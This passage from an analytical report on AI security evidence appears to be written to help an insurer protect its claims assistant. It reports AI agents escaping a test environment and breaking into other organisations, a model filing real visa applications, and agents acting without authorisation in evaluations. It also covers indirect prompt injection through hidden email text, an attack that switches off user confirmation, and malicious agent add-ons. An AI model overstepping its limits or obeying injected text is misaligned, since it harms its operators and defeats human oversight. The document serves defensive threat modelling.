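MONAI Label runs without a login by default, so its developers and the university share responsibility for leaving the program open. The university could have taken all three measures without knowing about the flaw. Mynavi News' *AIエージェントが約11分で未知の脆弱性を発見・悪用、AWSが攻撃の実態を報告* (2026) reports that the project's advisory recommends all of them. An owner who turns on the login now should also check for signs of an earlier intrusion, because the login doesn't remove files that an attacker has already planted.

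Users had to wait more than ten weeks after the attack for an official release that fixed the flaw. The developers added the fix to the public source code on 19 October, published their advisory on 18 November and released the corrected version, 0.8.6, on 22 November. During the 34 days between the source code change and the release, anyone who studied the code could have inferred the flaw from the fix, while users who relied on official releases remained exposed.

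CISA added the flaw to its KEV catalogue on 23 November and gave US federal agencies until 26 November to deal with it. A three-day cooldown with no exception for security fixes would have delayed version 0.8.6 until the day before that deadline. Delaying updates helps protect against malicious ones but can leave known flaws unfixed for longer, so the insurer has to decide in advance which updates skip the wait.

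### Threats from an organisation's own agents

A threat map should also include attacks that no outsider ordered. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its own agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into other organisations, including the AI company Hugging Face, according to ITPro's *88% of UK firms have had an "agentic security incident"* (2026). The insurer should therefore list its claims assistant as a possible source of threats as well as a target, and its limits on the assistant's access should apply even when nobody has tampered with an email.

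### How incidents come to light

The three main cases became public for reasons that have little to do with how common such attacks are. Aim Security was looking for flaws in Copilot, and a security company benefits from publishing what it finds. People noticed the LiteLLM malware because a programming error made it start new processes until the computer crashed. *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys* (Trend Micro, 2026) says that with better code the attackers might still have been stealing credentials unnoticed. Amazon learned of the MONAI Label attack because the attacker had left the Cairn server open to the internet without a login.

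This is selection bias, which arises when the cases people can see differ systematically from the ones they can't. Attackers who test their malware and secure their servers are less likely to appear in incident reports, as are victims who keep poor records. If a fraudster used white text in an email to obtain £400 from the insurer, its staff might record an ordinary fraudulent claim and never check the email for hidden text.

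The bias also affects what readers conclude about security measures. If an email filter stops 990 of 1,000 malicious emails and the other ten lead to incident reports, the filter has failed in every report despite stopping 99 per cent of the attacks. EchoLeak proves that someone could get past Microsoft's classifier, but readers can't tell from it how many other attacks the classifier had stopped.

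The Cairn server is unusually useful here because its history included failures. Other researchers have found similar material. Help Net Security reports that NorForge found more than 20 exposed Cairn control panels, and that Gambit Security used an attacker's server to reconstruct a campaign against online shops. In that campaign, attackers using Cairn and two other AI tools compromised at least 27 companies and stole more than 600,000 payment card records. But this evidence comes from attackers who left their servers exposed, and more careful attackers may choose different targets or succeed more often.

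Even when a report counts both targets and successes, dividing one by the other may not give the success rate. According to UA.News' *Amazon says AI agents found zero-day flaw in 11 minutes*, Palo Alto Networks linked Cairn to 25 operations against at least 19 organisations and found that at least ten had been compromised. Ten out of 19 is 53 per cent, but both numbers are minimums. Successful intrusions also tend to leave more evidence than failed ones, so the organisations that investigators know about may not be typical.

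### What the public ledgers contain

Manifold Security, the company that found the flaw in Claude's Chrome extension, keeps a ledger of incidents in which agents took harmful actions that their operators did not intend. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* (2026) reports that, as of 30 October 2026, the ledger contained 59 public cases from July 2025 to September 2026. The MONAI Label intrusion wouldn't meet the ledger's definition, because the agents did what their operator wanted.

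Companies disclosed incidents a median of 70 days after the first harmful action. The true median is probably longer, because the October ledger leaves out recent incidents that hadn't been disclosed yet. An incident from 15 September, for example, could be included only if somebody disclosed it within 45 days. The latest months will also seem to have had fewer incidents than they did until more reports arrive.

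Only 24 per cent of the cases (about 14) had a fully disclosed root cause. Only 12 per cent (about seven) named the exact model and version, which the insurer would need to be sure whether the agent used the same model as its own. Manifold also found that companies had not fully disclosed 92 per cent of the core details about the agents' setups, such as their standing instructions and reasoning settings. Without those details, other companies can't tell whether their own systems have the same weakness.

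Other databases differ in what they count as an incident. Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry* separates realised harm, in which an agent's actions had consequences for a real victim, from demonstrated capability, in which a researcher showed that harm was possible. By this standard, EchoLeak is a demonstrated capability, although Reddy and Gujral call it a "real-world" exploit in their subtitle. A count that mixes the two categories can't show how often victims suffer harm. Enkrypt AI argues that such counts are meaningless, which is a little too strong, because a demonstrated flaw still belongs on a threat map.

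PointGuard AI (2026), a security vendor, announced a tracker of nearly 80 significant cases, which include both documented incidents and demonstrated vulnerabilities. In the announcement, dated 18 February, the company reported that more than half occurred in the first 90 days of 2026, although only 49 days of the year had passed. The cases may still be accurate, but this inconsistency is a reason not to rely on the vendor's description of the trend.

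Public lists probably miss most incidents. In a poll by the software company ServiceNow, 88 per cent of UK firms reported a security incident involving agents in the past year, according to ITPro. ServiceNow has a commercial interest in the subject, and the respondents may have counted minor events. But even if only a small fraction of their incidents were serious, a worldwide list of 59 cases would be far from complete.

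### Why incident reports can't give rates

The number of incidents that reach a public ledger, $I$, is roughly

$$I = N \times r \times v \times d$$

where $N$ is the number of agents in use, $r$ the average number of incidents per agent over the period, $v$ the share of incidents that somebody notices and recognises, and $d$ the share of those that somebody discloses. The insurer wants to know $r$, but the ledger contains only $I$. If one incident in ten became public, Manifold's 59 cases would stand for about 590 incidents, and if one in a hundred did, for 5,900. To turn either number into a rate, the insurer would still need to know how many agents were running.

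Nobody has a good count of AI systems in use. Matias and Zhang (2026) write in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of AI agent tools by early 2026. The number of tools doesn't show how many systems are in use, because one tool may run at a thousand companies while another sits unused on a student's laptop.

The share of incidents that people notice can also change quickly. After OpenAI disclosed its agents' intrusion, other developers soon identified similar incidents that they had not previously discovered or disclosed, according to Matias and Zhang. The number of known incidents rose because companies checked their records for past events. An increase in yearly reports may therefore reflect better monitoring. A sudden fall could mean that agents have become safer, or that companies have become less willing to publish.

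Experiments have a known number of trials, but their results don't automatically apply to products in use. The UK AI Security Institute reported unauthorised real-world activity in 10 of 122 evaluation runs (8.2 per cent) in July 2026. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* warns against treating this as a failure rate for commercial AI. The testers had given the agents internet access and switched off some of the providers' safeguards to see the models' full capabilities. An insurer's assistant, for example, has different tools and a different task, and may have working safeguards.

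Incident reports are much better for correcting a threat map than for estimating how likely each threat is. One well-documented case is enough to show that an attack route exists. If the insurer's map had no entry for malicious gateway updates, the LiteLLM report would justify adding one, however rare such attacks are.

### Attempts to improve reporting

Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (August 2026) reported that the industry had no standard way to report security failures involving agents. A coalition of more than 120 organisations, including Nvidia, Cisco and CrowdStrike, has proposed a framework called the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Participating companies would have to disclose certain incidents and preserve detailed records of what went wrong. This could make reports more complete, but the framework wouldn't cover companies that don't take part.

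The US government has started to ask for reports as well. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a real State Department website in May and August, after a practice form failed to load. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts that the White House's Super Intelligence Force then said AI developers must disclose incidents immediately, and that it put a defence official in charge of designing the reporting process.

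On 16 October, NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA also published voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and evaluation of advanced AI. The practices cover "control incidents", in which a highly capable agent goes significantly beyond the limits of its task or of human oversight without being told to by its operator or an attacker. They are less relevant to an insurer that rents a finished model and connects it to a mailbox. Matias and Zhang argue for independent incident reporting that also covers openly available models and the agents built with them, because developers of the most advanced models can't observe everything that happens elsewhere.

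Faster disclosure can make users less safe if it comes before a fix. Hal Lonas, chief technology officer of the identity-checking company Trulioo, told IT Brew that 70 days is far too long, but that the right delay depends on the incident and how long the company needs to fix the vulnerability. Jack Nelson, the security chief at the software company Ivanti, suggested telling users of the affected software before the public. Anyone can download MONAI Label, so its developers may not have known who all its users were.

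The insurer can keep its own records without waiting for a common standard. Eurasia Review proposes that reports of near misses, in which a failure caused no harm, state the agent's assignment, the limit it crossed, the evidence, how people contained the failure and its effects. The insurer could record the same details whenever its account check blocks a payment the assistant requested. It also knows how many emails the assistant processed, so it could calculate how often the check blocks a payment, which it can't learn from any public ledger.

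## Surveys and expert panels: what practitioners see and who they hold responsible

The insurer can't learn from incident ledgers how often attacks happen, and it has to make many decisions without measurements. Researchers have therefore asked people who work with AI which risks they consider most serious, what their organisations do about those risks and who should deal with them. The answers are opinions and self-reports, so they depend heavily on who is asked and how the questions are worded.

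### How 272 experts rated AI risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see each other's anonymous answers between rounds. This clears up disagreements caused by misunderstandings and leaves the real ones visible. The 272 participants came from 37 countries, and each had at least two years of relevant experience or three substantial research contributions.

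In September 2025, the experts gave their first ratings and could add reasons. In October, they saw charts of everyone's ratings along with the written reasons, and could revise their own ratings. They did the same in November, and 214 of them completed all three rounds. The survey form filled in each expert's earlier answers automatically, which saved time but probably encouraged people to leave their ratings unchanged.

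The study covered 24 risks, and experts rated only those they knew about. Of these experts, 103 had expertise in "AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks", the category that includes the claims assistant's weakness to hidden instructions. For each risk they rated, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm by 2030, from negligible to catastrophic. More than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses counted as catastrophic.

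AI system security was not among the five most severe risks. The experts also considered a scenario in which governments and organisations take pragmatic, cost-effective precautions. On average, they still gave five risks more than a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe in that scenario, and all 24 at least 5 per cent. Security was not one of those five, so its average estimate must lie between 5 and 10 per cent.

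The experts ranked "weapons and cyberattacks" much higher, but that category covers people who use AI as a weapon, for instance to write malware. They gave it a 21 per cent chance of catastrophe without new precautions, and 26.8 per cent of them named it among their three greatest concerns, more than any other risk. These figures are not evidence that the experts worry about attacks on AI systems like the claims assistant.

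The insurer still has reason to worry about AI system security, despite its lower rank. The study's scale counts a financial loss below $10,000 as negligible, which would include a £400 fraud. The experts also rated sectors, and they considered finance and insurance highly vulnerable to attacks on AI systems.

The probabilities are also poor forecasts. Saeri and colleagues point out that their participants are specialists in AI risk with no record of accurate predictions, and that specialists like these often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. People who worry about AI may also be more willing to complete a long survey about its dangers. The researchers invited 826 people, directly or through colleagues, and 163 completed the survey.

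### Who should secure the system?

The experts rated how responsible seven kinds of actor were for each of 24 risks, on a scale from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible). Developers of general-purpose AI and governments, regulators and standards bodies received median ratings of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk. Members of the public affected by AI received medians of 2 or 3 for most risks. Deployers were in between, with moderate to high ratings for many risks.

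The study's definition of consensus allows considerable disagreement. It required at least 90 per cent of the ratings to be within one point of the median, and more than 60 per cent to be exactly on it (a supplement to the study puts the second threshold at 50 per cent). If the median is 4, one expert can call developers moderately responsible and another primarily responsible without breaking the consensus.

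Saeri and colleagues defend the emphasis on developers by arguing that many organisations use the same model, so a safeguard in the model can reduce many kinds of harm at once. They argue that a deployer's measures, by contrast, would come too late or cover too little to prevent the most severe harms.

One participant rejected this view for AI system security. This expert argued that the vulnerability is in the system rather than the model and that nobody expects a system to secure itself, so whoever deploys it must manage its known and unknown weaknesses. A developer that offers its model as a service is also a deployer and has the same duty. The expert added that it is difficult to hold even ordinary software vendors responsible for flaws in their products.

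The comment credits the logician Gödel with the idea that a system can't secure itself, but his theorems are about what formal systems can prove and don't stop a developer from making a model harder to deceive. The practical part of the argument is stronger. An expert with experience at a deployer made a similar case about privacy, because the deployer chooses the model's supplier, what data to send and how long to keep the logs. Saeri and colleagues selected comments partly to reflect views that several experts shared, but they don't report how many held this one.

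For the claims assistant, the dissenting expert is right that the danger arises when the insurer connects the model to a mailbox and a payment tool. The argument about scale is much weaker here than for weapons, because a cap on payments takes effect before the money leaves and only has to protect one insurer. But outside safeguards will sometimes fail, as another participant noted, so the insurer still depends on the developer to make the model itself more resistant.

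Some of the disagreement may come from the question itself. The study defined responsibility as a mixture of obligation, capability and causal influence, but experts gave each party a single rating. An expert might think that the developer is most able to prevent injections but that the insurer has the greater duty to check its own payments. Two experts who share these views could still give different ratings because they weigh capability and obligation differently.

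Saeri and colleagues consider disagreement about responsibility largely a matter of values, which more data would not settle. That is true of who ought to prevent attacks, but testing can show who is able to. If the insurer's account check stops most of the attacks that get past the model, the insurer can prevent those attacks, regardless of who ought to pay for the work.

The two parties in this dispute had a small part in the ratings. Among participants who gave their type of employer, 45 per cent worked at universities and only nine (4 per cent) at companies developing the most advanced AI. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design. Banks usually deploy AI models that others developed, so they could benefit if developers had to take more responsibility. According to Saeri and colleagues, the bank did not influence how they collected, analysed or reported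 the data.

They also warn that when many parties share responsibility, none may take it. The insurer could assume that its provider filters out hidden instructions, while the provider assumes that the insurer checks every payment. Each could reasonably blame the other after a fraud.

### What a smaller panel wanted done first

In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked instead which projects would improve AI security most. The agenda, published in July, comes from the research organisation RAND, the AI security company Irregular and several other institutions. It focuses on the most advanced AI systems and the companies that develop them.

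The researchers invited 30 people to initial interviews and spoke to five. They drew up a list of 60 possible projects from these conversations. Fourteen experts (seven from industry, four from government and three from civil society) then met in a workshop, where they added ideas and rated each project's importance from 1 to 5. Seven other experts estimated the effort each project would take. The researchers also searched public sources for existing work, and ended up with scores for 68 projects.

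To calculate average importance, Gekker and colleagues converted the ratings from 1 to 5 into −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100. They then estimated cost-effectiveness as

$$\text{cost-effectiveness} = \frac{\text{average importance}}{\text{average effort} \times (\text{existing efforts} + 1)}$$

The last term assumes that a new project would share the credit equally with all the existing ones.

| Project | Importance | Cost-effectiveness |
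|---|---|---|
| National strategy to deter theft and sabotage of AI | 46.89 (1st) | 0.18 |
| Sharing intelligence about threats with AI companies | 46.75 (2nd) | 0.14 |
| Permission frameworks for agents | 46.00 (3rd) | 0.03 |
| Protocols for auditing AI companies and systems | 36.83 (8th) | 1.74 (2nd) |
| Specifications for top-tier red-teaming | 18.00 | 1.27 (3rd) |
| Public collection of security guidance | 8.75 | 2.29 (1st) |

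The agenda's published list of cost-effective projects puts red-teaming second, because it leaves out the auditing protocols.

The exact order means little because if one of the 14 experts changed a rating from 4 to 5, the project's average would rise by at least 6.4 points, more than the gap between first and fifth place in importance. Incident sharing has firmer support than its single score suggests. The agenda combines three projects under that heading, and all three reached a top ten, two for importance and one for cost-effectiveness.

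Permission frameworks, which set what an agent may do with its tools and let people audit it, score very low on cost-effectiveness, either because the work is hard or because many others already do it. That score matters to a funder considering another project, but the insurer wants a good framework to use and benefits if several groups have already worked on one. It can also limit its own assistant's permissions without waiting for a general framework.

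Several contributors could profit if others follow their advice. Gekker and two other authors work for Irregular, which sells red-teaming and security audits. Two of the three co-founded the company and own shares in it. Irregular's researchers also helped design the interviews and the workshop. Another author co-founded Watertight AI, whose products monitor agents. According to the disclosure statement, the recommendations on agent permissions could expand Watertight's market.

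RAND had independent reviewers examine the agenda. The reviewers had no financial stake in organisations that the recommendations could affect, and they read the full disclosure before starting. RAND asked them whether the interviews, workshop or scoring could favour the authors with conflicts of interest, and whether the evidence supported the recommendations. The disclosure statement includes these questions but not the reviewers' answers.

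Such a review can catch an exaggerated claim more easily than a biased choice of participants or a missed project. For example, if the researchers had found no existing work on red-teaming specifications but missed one project, the correct cost-effectiveness score would be half as high, and the item would fall from third place to sixth. The experts also disagreed more about this item's importance than about that of most others. Agent permissions have stronger support, because the workshop rated them highly and the competitions showed how often attackers can make agents misuse their tools.

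### What companies say about their own practice

Surveys have found for years that practitioners are poorly prepared. For *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), Kumar and colleagues at Microsoft interviewed people at 28 organisations, 25 of which said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. The sample was far too small to represent industry as a whole.

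Grosse and colleagues later surveyed larger samples. *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, first released in 2022, asked 139 practitioners about attacks and concerns. It found that their prior knowledge influenced how they perceived the threat, so surveys of concern partly measure what respondents already know. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2024) surveyed 271 practitioners and concluded that academic research often gives attackers access to information they would rarely have in practice. Both surveys were conducted when far fewer companies used agents.

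Gekker and colleagues cite the World Economic Forum's more recent *Global Cybersecurity Outlook* for 2025, in which 66 per cent of organisations expected AI to affect cybersecurity significantly in the coming year, but only 37 per cent had processes to assess the security of AI tools before deployment. They see this as evidence that adoption is outpacing security. The two figures cover slightly different subjects, though, because a company that expects criminals to write better phishing emails with AI counts towards the 66 per cent even if it uses no AI itself.

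The 37 per cent figure also depends on what counts as a process. An insurer that sends its model provider a one-page questionnaire could answer yes, and so could one that spends a month attacking its own assistant. Neither answer would show whether the insurer tests again after the provider changes the model.

Questions about incidents are even harder to interpret. The counts may be too high if respondents include minor events, as they may have done in the ServiceNow poll, or too low if companies with poor monitoring don't notice incidents.

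Suppose 100 insurers log their assistants' actions and 100 don't, and 20 insurers in each group suffer one successful attack each. If the first group notices 15 of its attacks and the second notices three, a survey that all 200 answer honestly would find that 9 per cent had suffered an attack, although the true share was 20 per cent. Insurers with logs would also appear to be attacked five times as often as those without.

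Surveys are more reliable about what respondents can observe directly. A security manager knows whether the company has a list of its AI systems and whether anybody tested them before use. A vendor's survey may still over-represent people who are interested in its products. Expert panels can likewise show what experts prioritize and where they disagree. The insurer can use both to find gaps in its own practice, but it shouldn't copy their percentages into its threat map as probabilities of attack.

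### Where the priorities match what happens in the field

The agenda's top ten projects for importance have little to do with most of the attacks that researchers observe. They include a deterrence strategy and tamper-proof hardware to protect model weights from theft, while internet scans and decoy servers mainly reveal missing logins and ordinary software flaws. This is partly because the experts were choosing research projects for the whole field, and turning on a login doesn't require research, even if it would prevent many attacks.

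The two kinds of evidence also cover different attackers. Experts told Gekker and colleagues that foreign states were targeting American AI capabilities. A spy who steals model weights has no reason to touch a decoy server, and the victim may keep the theft secret. Government and industry experts may still know of such cases, but outsiders can't check what they say. An insurer that rents a model has no weights to protect, so it can leave this threat to the model's provider.

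The experts' views and the field evidence agree more closely on agents and the systems around them. One participant in the Delphi study expected agents, plug-ins, software supply chains and stolen keys to make the attack surface grow faster than its protection. The study's last round ended four months before the malicious LiteLLM updates, which involved both a supply chain and stolen keys. The same participant expected measures such as signed software to make the worst incidents rarer, but substantial ones to remain common as more organisations adopted AI.

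Incident sharing and red-teaming standards would also improve the evidence. Most cases in Manifold's ledger lack a full root cause, and published attack success rates are hard to compare. If providers had to report the number of attempts, the attacker's knowledge and the safeguards in use, the insurer could compare two models on the same basis before renting one.

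## Published threat catalogues: how they are built and what they leave out

The insurer can't read every vulnerability record, experiment and incident report before it decides how to protect its claims assistant. Several organisations have done much of that reading and sorted the attacks into public catalogues. These catalogues mostly summarise the kinds of evidence covered in the earlier sections, so they share its gaps. Their compilers also decide what counts as an attack on AI and how to distinguish one attack from another.

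### The structure of MITRE ATLAS

MITRE modelled ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems) on ATT&CK, its older catalogue of how attackers break into ordinary computer systems. ATLAS has four main kinds of entry. A tactic is the attacker's goal at one stage of an attack, such as getting into the system or stealing data. A technique is a way to achieve that goal, and some techniques have narrower sub-techniques. A mitigation is a measure against one or more techniques. A case study describes one attack and assigns a technique to each step.

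The July 2026 release of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) has 16 tactics, 14 of which have counterparts in ATT&CK. The other two are AI Model Access, which means getting some way to use or inspect a model, and AI Attack Staging, which means preparing the attack, for instance by training a copy of the victim's model to practise on.

Some entries contain details the insurer might not have thought of. MITRE's Active Scanning entry describes attackers who email a company's service addresses and study the replies for signs that an AI agent manages the inbox. A fraudster could do this with a harmless question about a policy, weeks before sending a false claim.

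### How an attack becomes an entry

Anyone can propose a technique, mitigation or case study for ATLAS. Many additions come from companies. Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, says its researchers kept an open-source list of attacks on agents and worked with MITRE in autumn 2025 to move 14 techniques and sub-techniques from it into ATLAS. A single published finding can also lead to an entry. SesameOp, a hidden program that received commands through an OpenAI service for building assistants, became a case study and, according to Zenity, also inspired a new technique.

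Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, thank 16 organisations for contributing to a recent round of additions. Five are banks, whose concerns are probably close to the insurer's. Several others sell security products and could benefit if customers worry about the threats they submit. This incentive may affect which threats get an entry first, though it doesn't make the entries wrong.

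Submissions can also add real crimes to a catalogue. A fact sheet by MITRE (2023) mentions a case study of an attack on a facial recognition system used by a foreign tax authority, with losses of over $77 million.

### The three maturity grades

In autumn 2025, MITRE began to publish a maturity grade for each technique, which shows the strongest kind of evidence that it works. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines the grades:

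| Grade | Required evidence | Example from the July 2026 file |
|---|---|---|
| Feasible | It worked in a research or academic setting | Requests designed to waste a model's computing power |
| Demonstrated | It worked in a red-team exercise or demonstration on a realistic AI-enabled system | Indirect prompt injection |
| Realised | An attacker used it in a real incident | Malicious code hidden in a model file |

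The grades help separate real-world attacks from laboratory ones, but MITRE doesn't apply them consistently. It grades phishing with deepfakes (AI-generated voices or videos of real people) as only "feasible", although the entry refers to a reported $25 million fraud against the engineering company Arup. Obtaining a model's system prompt is "feasible" in one entry and "demonstrated" in another.

A general entry can also have a higher grade than one of its parts. MITRE grades prompt injection as a whole "realised", and the direct form too, but grades the indirect form only "demonstrated". An insurer worried about indirect injection could look up the general entry and wrongly conclude that MITRE had recorded a real case of it. Unit 42 has found web pages containing instructions for agents to make payments, so the indirect form's grade may also depend on whether an attempt with no known victim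 counts as a real incident.

Few techniques have the lowest grade. Of the 77 techniques with the lowest numbers in the July file, 37 are realised, 36 demonstrated and only four feasible. Conventional techniques have better evidence of real use. Of the 21 with a listed counterpart in ATT&CK, 15 (71 per cent) are realised, compared with 22 of the other 56 (39 per cent). This is consistent with the attacks that researchers have observed on AI servers, which are mostly conventional. But some conventional techniques, such as registering accounts or renting servers, are part of so many attacks that almost any incident could give them the top grade.

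### How much of the growth is new

Between autumn 2025 and May 2026, the number of techniques rose by about half:

| Release | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Mitigations | Case studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | 15 | 66 | 46 | 26 | 33 |
| November 2025 | 16 | 84 | 56 | 32 | 42 |
| May 2026 | 16 | 101 | not given | not given | 57 |

The autumn figures come from MITRE's release notes, and the November figures from *MITRE ATLAS explained*, a guide by the security vendor Vectra AI. The May figures for tactics and techniques come from a copy of the data file published by MITRE (2026), and those for case studies from *MITRE ATLAS*, a glossary entry by CyberDefenders.

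The first figure for techniques may be too low. The July 2026 file contains at least 73 techniques with creation dates up to 30 September 2025, seven more than the release notes counted. That release added seven full techniques, so MITRE may have counted before adding them. If so, the catalogue grew by 11 techniques by November, not 18. Alternatively, MITRE may have later turned some sub-techniques into full techniques and kept their original dates.

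Part of the growth comes from wider scope. The sixteenth tactic, Lateral Movement, means moving from one part of a victim's network to another, which intruders did long before anyone attacked AI. At the end of October 2025, MITRE also created entries for listing the programs that run on a machine, copying stored passwords and collecting information about employees. All three techniques have counterparts in ATT&CK. They belong in a catalogue of attacks on AI systems because attackers use them to reach such systems, but the new entries don't mean that attackers had invented new techniques.

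Dividing existing entries more finely mainly increases the number of sub-techniques. ATLAS has had an entry since 2021 for running up a victim's AI bill. In March 2026, MITRE added three sub-techniques that the original entry could have covered: sending very many cheap requests, sending a few expensive ones, and getting an agent to do pointless work.

Other entries describe new attacks that became possible only with new kinds of product, such as planting a false memory in an agent that stores memories. In July 2026, MITRE added an attack on the template that some model files contain for assembling prompts. An attacker who changes this template can insert hidden instructions into later requests without changing the model's weights.

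Even some of the additions about agents describe old kinds of attack. Of the seven full techniques that came from Zenity's list, three cover discovering an agent's settings, changing them and stealing the keys stored there, all of which intruders have long done to other software. The other four depend on a model that has a memory or can reach documents and tools. MITRE doesn't label additions by reason, so nobody can say exactly how much of the growth comes from newly invented attacks, but the rise from 66 to 101 clearly overstates their number.

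The number of case studies, which rose from 33 to 57, is a better guide to new events. But it also depends on how many cases people write up, and many of the case studies describe demonstrations by researchers.

### The OpenClaw investigation

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that can act on its users' computers and accounts without constant supervision. On 9 February 2026, MITRE (2026) published a rapid investigation of four cases that had become known in the previous 16 days:

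| Date | What researchers did | Main steps in ATLAS terms |
|---|---|---|
| 25 January | Found hundreds of control panels open to the internet, read stored keys and gave an agent orders through its chat window | Credentials from agent configuration, direct prompt injection, tool invocation |
| 26 January | Published an add-on with a hidden prompt that made the agent run their code | Supply-chain compromise, prompt injection |
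| 1 February | Built a link that took over the user's computer after one click | Malicious link, changed agent configuration, escape to the host computer |
| 3 February | Built a web page with hidden instructions that gave them lasting control of an agent | Indirect prompt injection, tool invocation, changed agent configuration |

The one-click attack exploited a flaw in a particular version of the software, and that flaw has a CVE number. The add-on was a proof of concept. Its makers exploited weaknesses in the registry to make it look trustworthy, and it reached more than 4,000 downloads within an hour, though some of those may have been part of the deception.

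MITRE combined the four cases into one attack graph and found three recurring techniques: direct and indirect prompt injection, use of the agent's tools, and changes to the agent's configuration. Sundar (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, calls such techniques chokepoints. They correspond to the shared steps in the insurer's attack graph.

MITRE proposes countering prompt injection with filters and similar guardrails, and with restrictions on the tools an agent may use while it handles untrusted data. For destructive actions and data theft, it adds human approval. Other measures include separating the parts of an agent, protecting its memory, logging its activity and narrowing its permissions.

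But for configuration changes, one of the three shared steps, the table of measures lists only "Still Under Investigation". This is a serious gap because the one-click attack could switch off the setting that asks the user for confirmation, and so remove the human approval that MITRE recommends as a defence against other steps. The same attack needed no prompt injection, so a filter for suspicious text would not have stopped it.

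The insurer can close this gap without waiting for MITRE by keeping the payment limit and the approval rule in a separate program that the assistant cannot modify.

The investigation is less convincing about likelihood, because researchers found or staged all four cases. Researchers look for new and impressive attacks, whereas a criminal who can get in through an open control panel has little reason to build anything more elaborate. MITRE suggests focusing on the techniques it saw most often to find the most likely vulnerabilities, and using maturity as a proxy for how likely an attack is in the real world. But techniques that recur in these four cases may not be common in real attacks, and four is a very small sample even of demonstrations.

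The report also exaggerates how new the attacks were. MITRE describes seven new techniques as unique to OpenClaw, but says on the same page that all of them had been demonstrated or realised elsewhere. Malicious Link, which MITRE created on 30 January, has a counterpart in ATT&CK. A later blog post by the vendor Adversa AI, *OpenClaw attacks* (2026), refers to "four confirmed attack cases", which a reader could easily take to mean four crimes.

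The investigation was still useful for sorting the cases. Within a week of the last one, OpenClaw users had a shared description of four unrelated discoveries and could see which steps the discoveries had in common. OpenClaw's *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)*, a draft maintained by the project's community, uses the same catalogue.

### One threat in six catalogues

Suppose the insurer wants to look up its main worry, the email with white text that leads to a £400 payment. ATLAS has no single entry for this. The insurer has to put it together from several:

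1. The fraudster hides the text. LLM Prompt Obfuscation explicitly includes text in the same colour as the background.
2. The model reads the text and follows it, which is indirect prompt injection.
3. The assistant uses its payment tool, which is AI Agent Tool Invocation.
4. The insurer loses money, which is Financial Harm.

The first three steps are demonstrated and the fourth is realised. The evidence for each step may come from a different attack, so the whole sequence may never have happened. Financial Harm covers any theft or fraud, including cases unrelated to email.

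Two careful people could also build the sequence differently. ATLAS has a separate sub-technique for injections triggered by an event, and it gives incoming emails as an example of an event that can activate an agent. The white text is therefore both an indirect and a triggered injection. If the insurer and its model provider each count threats by ATLAS entry, they could get different totals for the same attack.

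The taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues at NIST covers indirect prompt injection in its section on generative AI. It groups attacks largely by what the attacker wants to damage. An unauthorised payment would violate integrity, because the system no longer does what its owner intended. Unlike ATLAS, the taxonomy is meant to give researchers and standards bodies common definitions, and it doesn't follow an attacker from one step to the next.

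OWASP, the non-profit behind the AI Exchange, also publishes two short lists. The 2025 edition of its top ten for language model applications puts direct and indirect prompt injection under one entry. The payment belongs under another, Excessive Agency, which covers systems that can do more than they need to. The top ten for agentic applications similarly divides the threat between Agent Goal Hijack and tool misuse.

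The OWASP AI Exchange, written by more than 170 selected experts, is much longer, at over 300 pages. It groups threats by whether they enter through the system's inputs, during development, or through conventional attacks on the running system. Prompt injection is an input threat. The Exchange lists limits on what the assistant may do among its general controls, because they help against many threats.

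*AI Security Map* (Kato, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2025), from the Japanese company KDDI Research, starts from the damage. It separates the qualities an AI system should have, such as confidentiality and integrity, from the effects on people and society, and then links the two. In the paper's example, prompt injection makes a model reveal personal information, which breaches confidentiality. The fraudulent payment would start with a loss of integrity instead, and the insurer would then ask who bears the loss, which might be the insurer itself or an honest customer whose policy now shows a claim they never made.

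| Catalogue | The injection | The payment |
|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | Own sub-technique, plus one for hiding the text | A step in which the attacker uses a tool, then financial harm |
| NIST taxonomy | Own entry | A violation of integrity |
| OWASP list for language model applications | Shares an entry with direct injection | A system with too much freedom to act |
| OWASP list for agents | Hijack of the agent's goal | Misuse of a tool |
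| OWASP AI Exchange | An input threat | A reason to limit what the system can do |
| AI Security Map | An attack that damages a quality of the system | The link from that damage to the people harmed |

All six catalogues have a category for the injection, but they differ in whether they describe the payment as an attacker's step, a design mistake or a kind of damage. These descriptions lead to different measures. An insurer that reads the ATLAS entry might block the payment tool whenever the assistant has just read an email. One that reads Excessive Agency might ask whether the assistant needs a payment tool at all. From the AI Security Map, an insurer would see that it should correct the customer's record after a fraud.

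The agreement about injection is weaker evidence than six independent confirmations would be, because the compilers use each other's work. In ATLAS, the sub-technique for resource-intensive requests refers to the OWASP list for language models. The OWASP AI Exchange contributed 70 pages to a draft European standard and another 70 to an international one, so an insurer may find the same advice in a standard and mistake it for independent confirmation.

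### Old comparisons of coverage

Published comparisons between catalogues go out of date quickly. The OWASP AI Exchange warns that the top ten for language models is intentionally incomplete, and cites prompt security as an example of what it omits. But the list's 2025 edition has an entry on leaked system prompts, so that example can now apply only to other prompts, such as the text users type.

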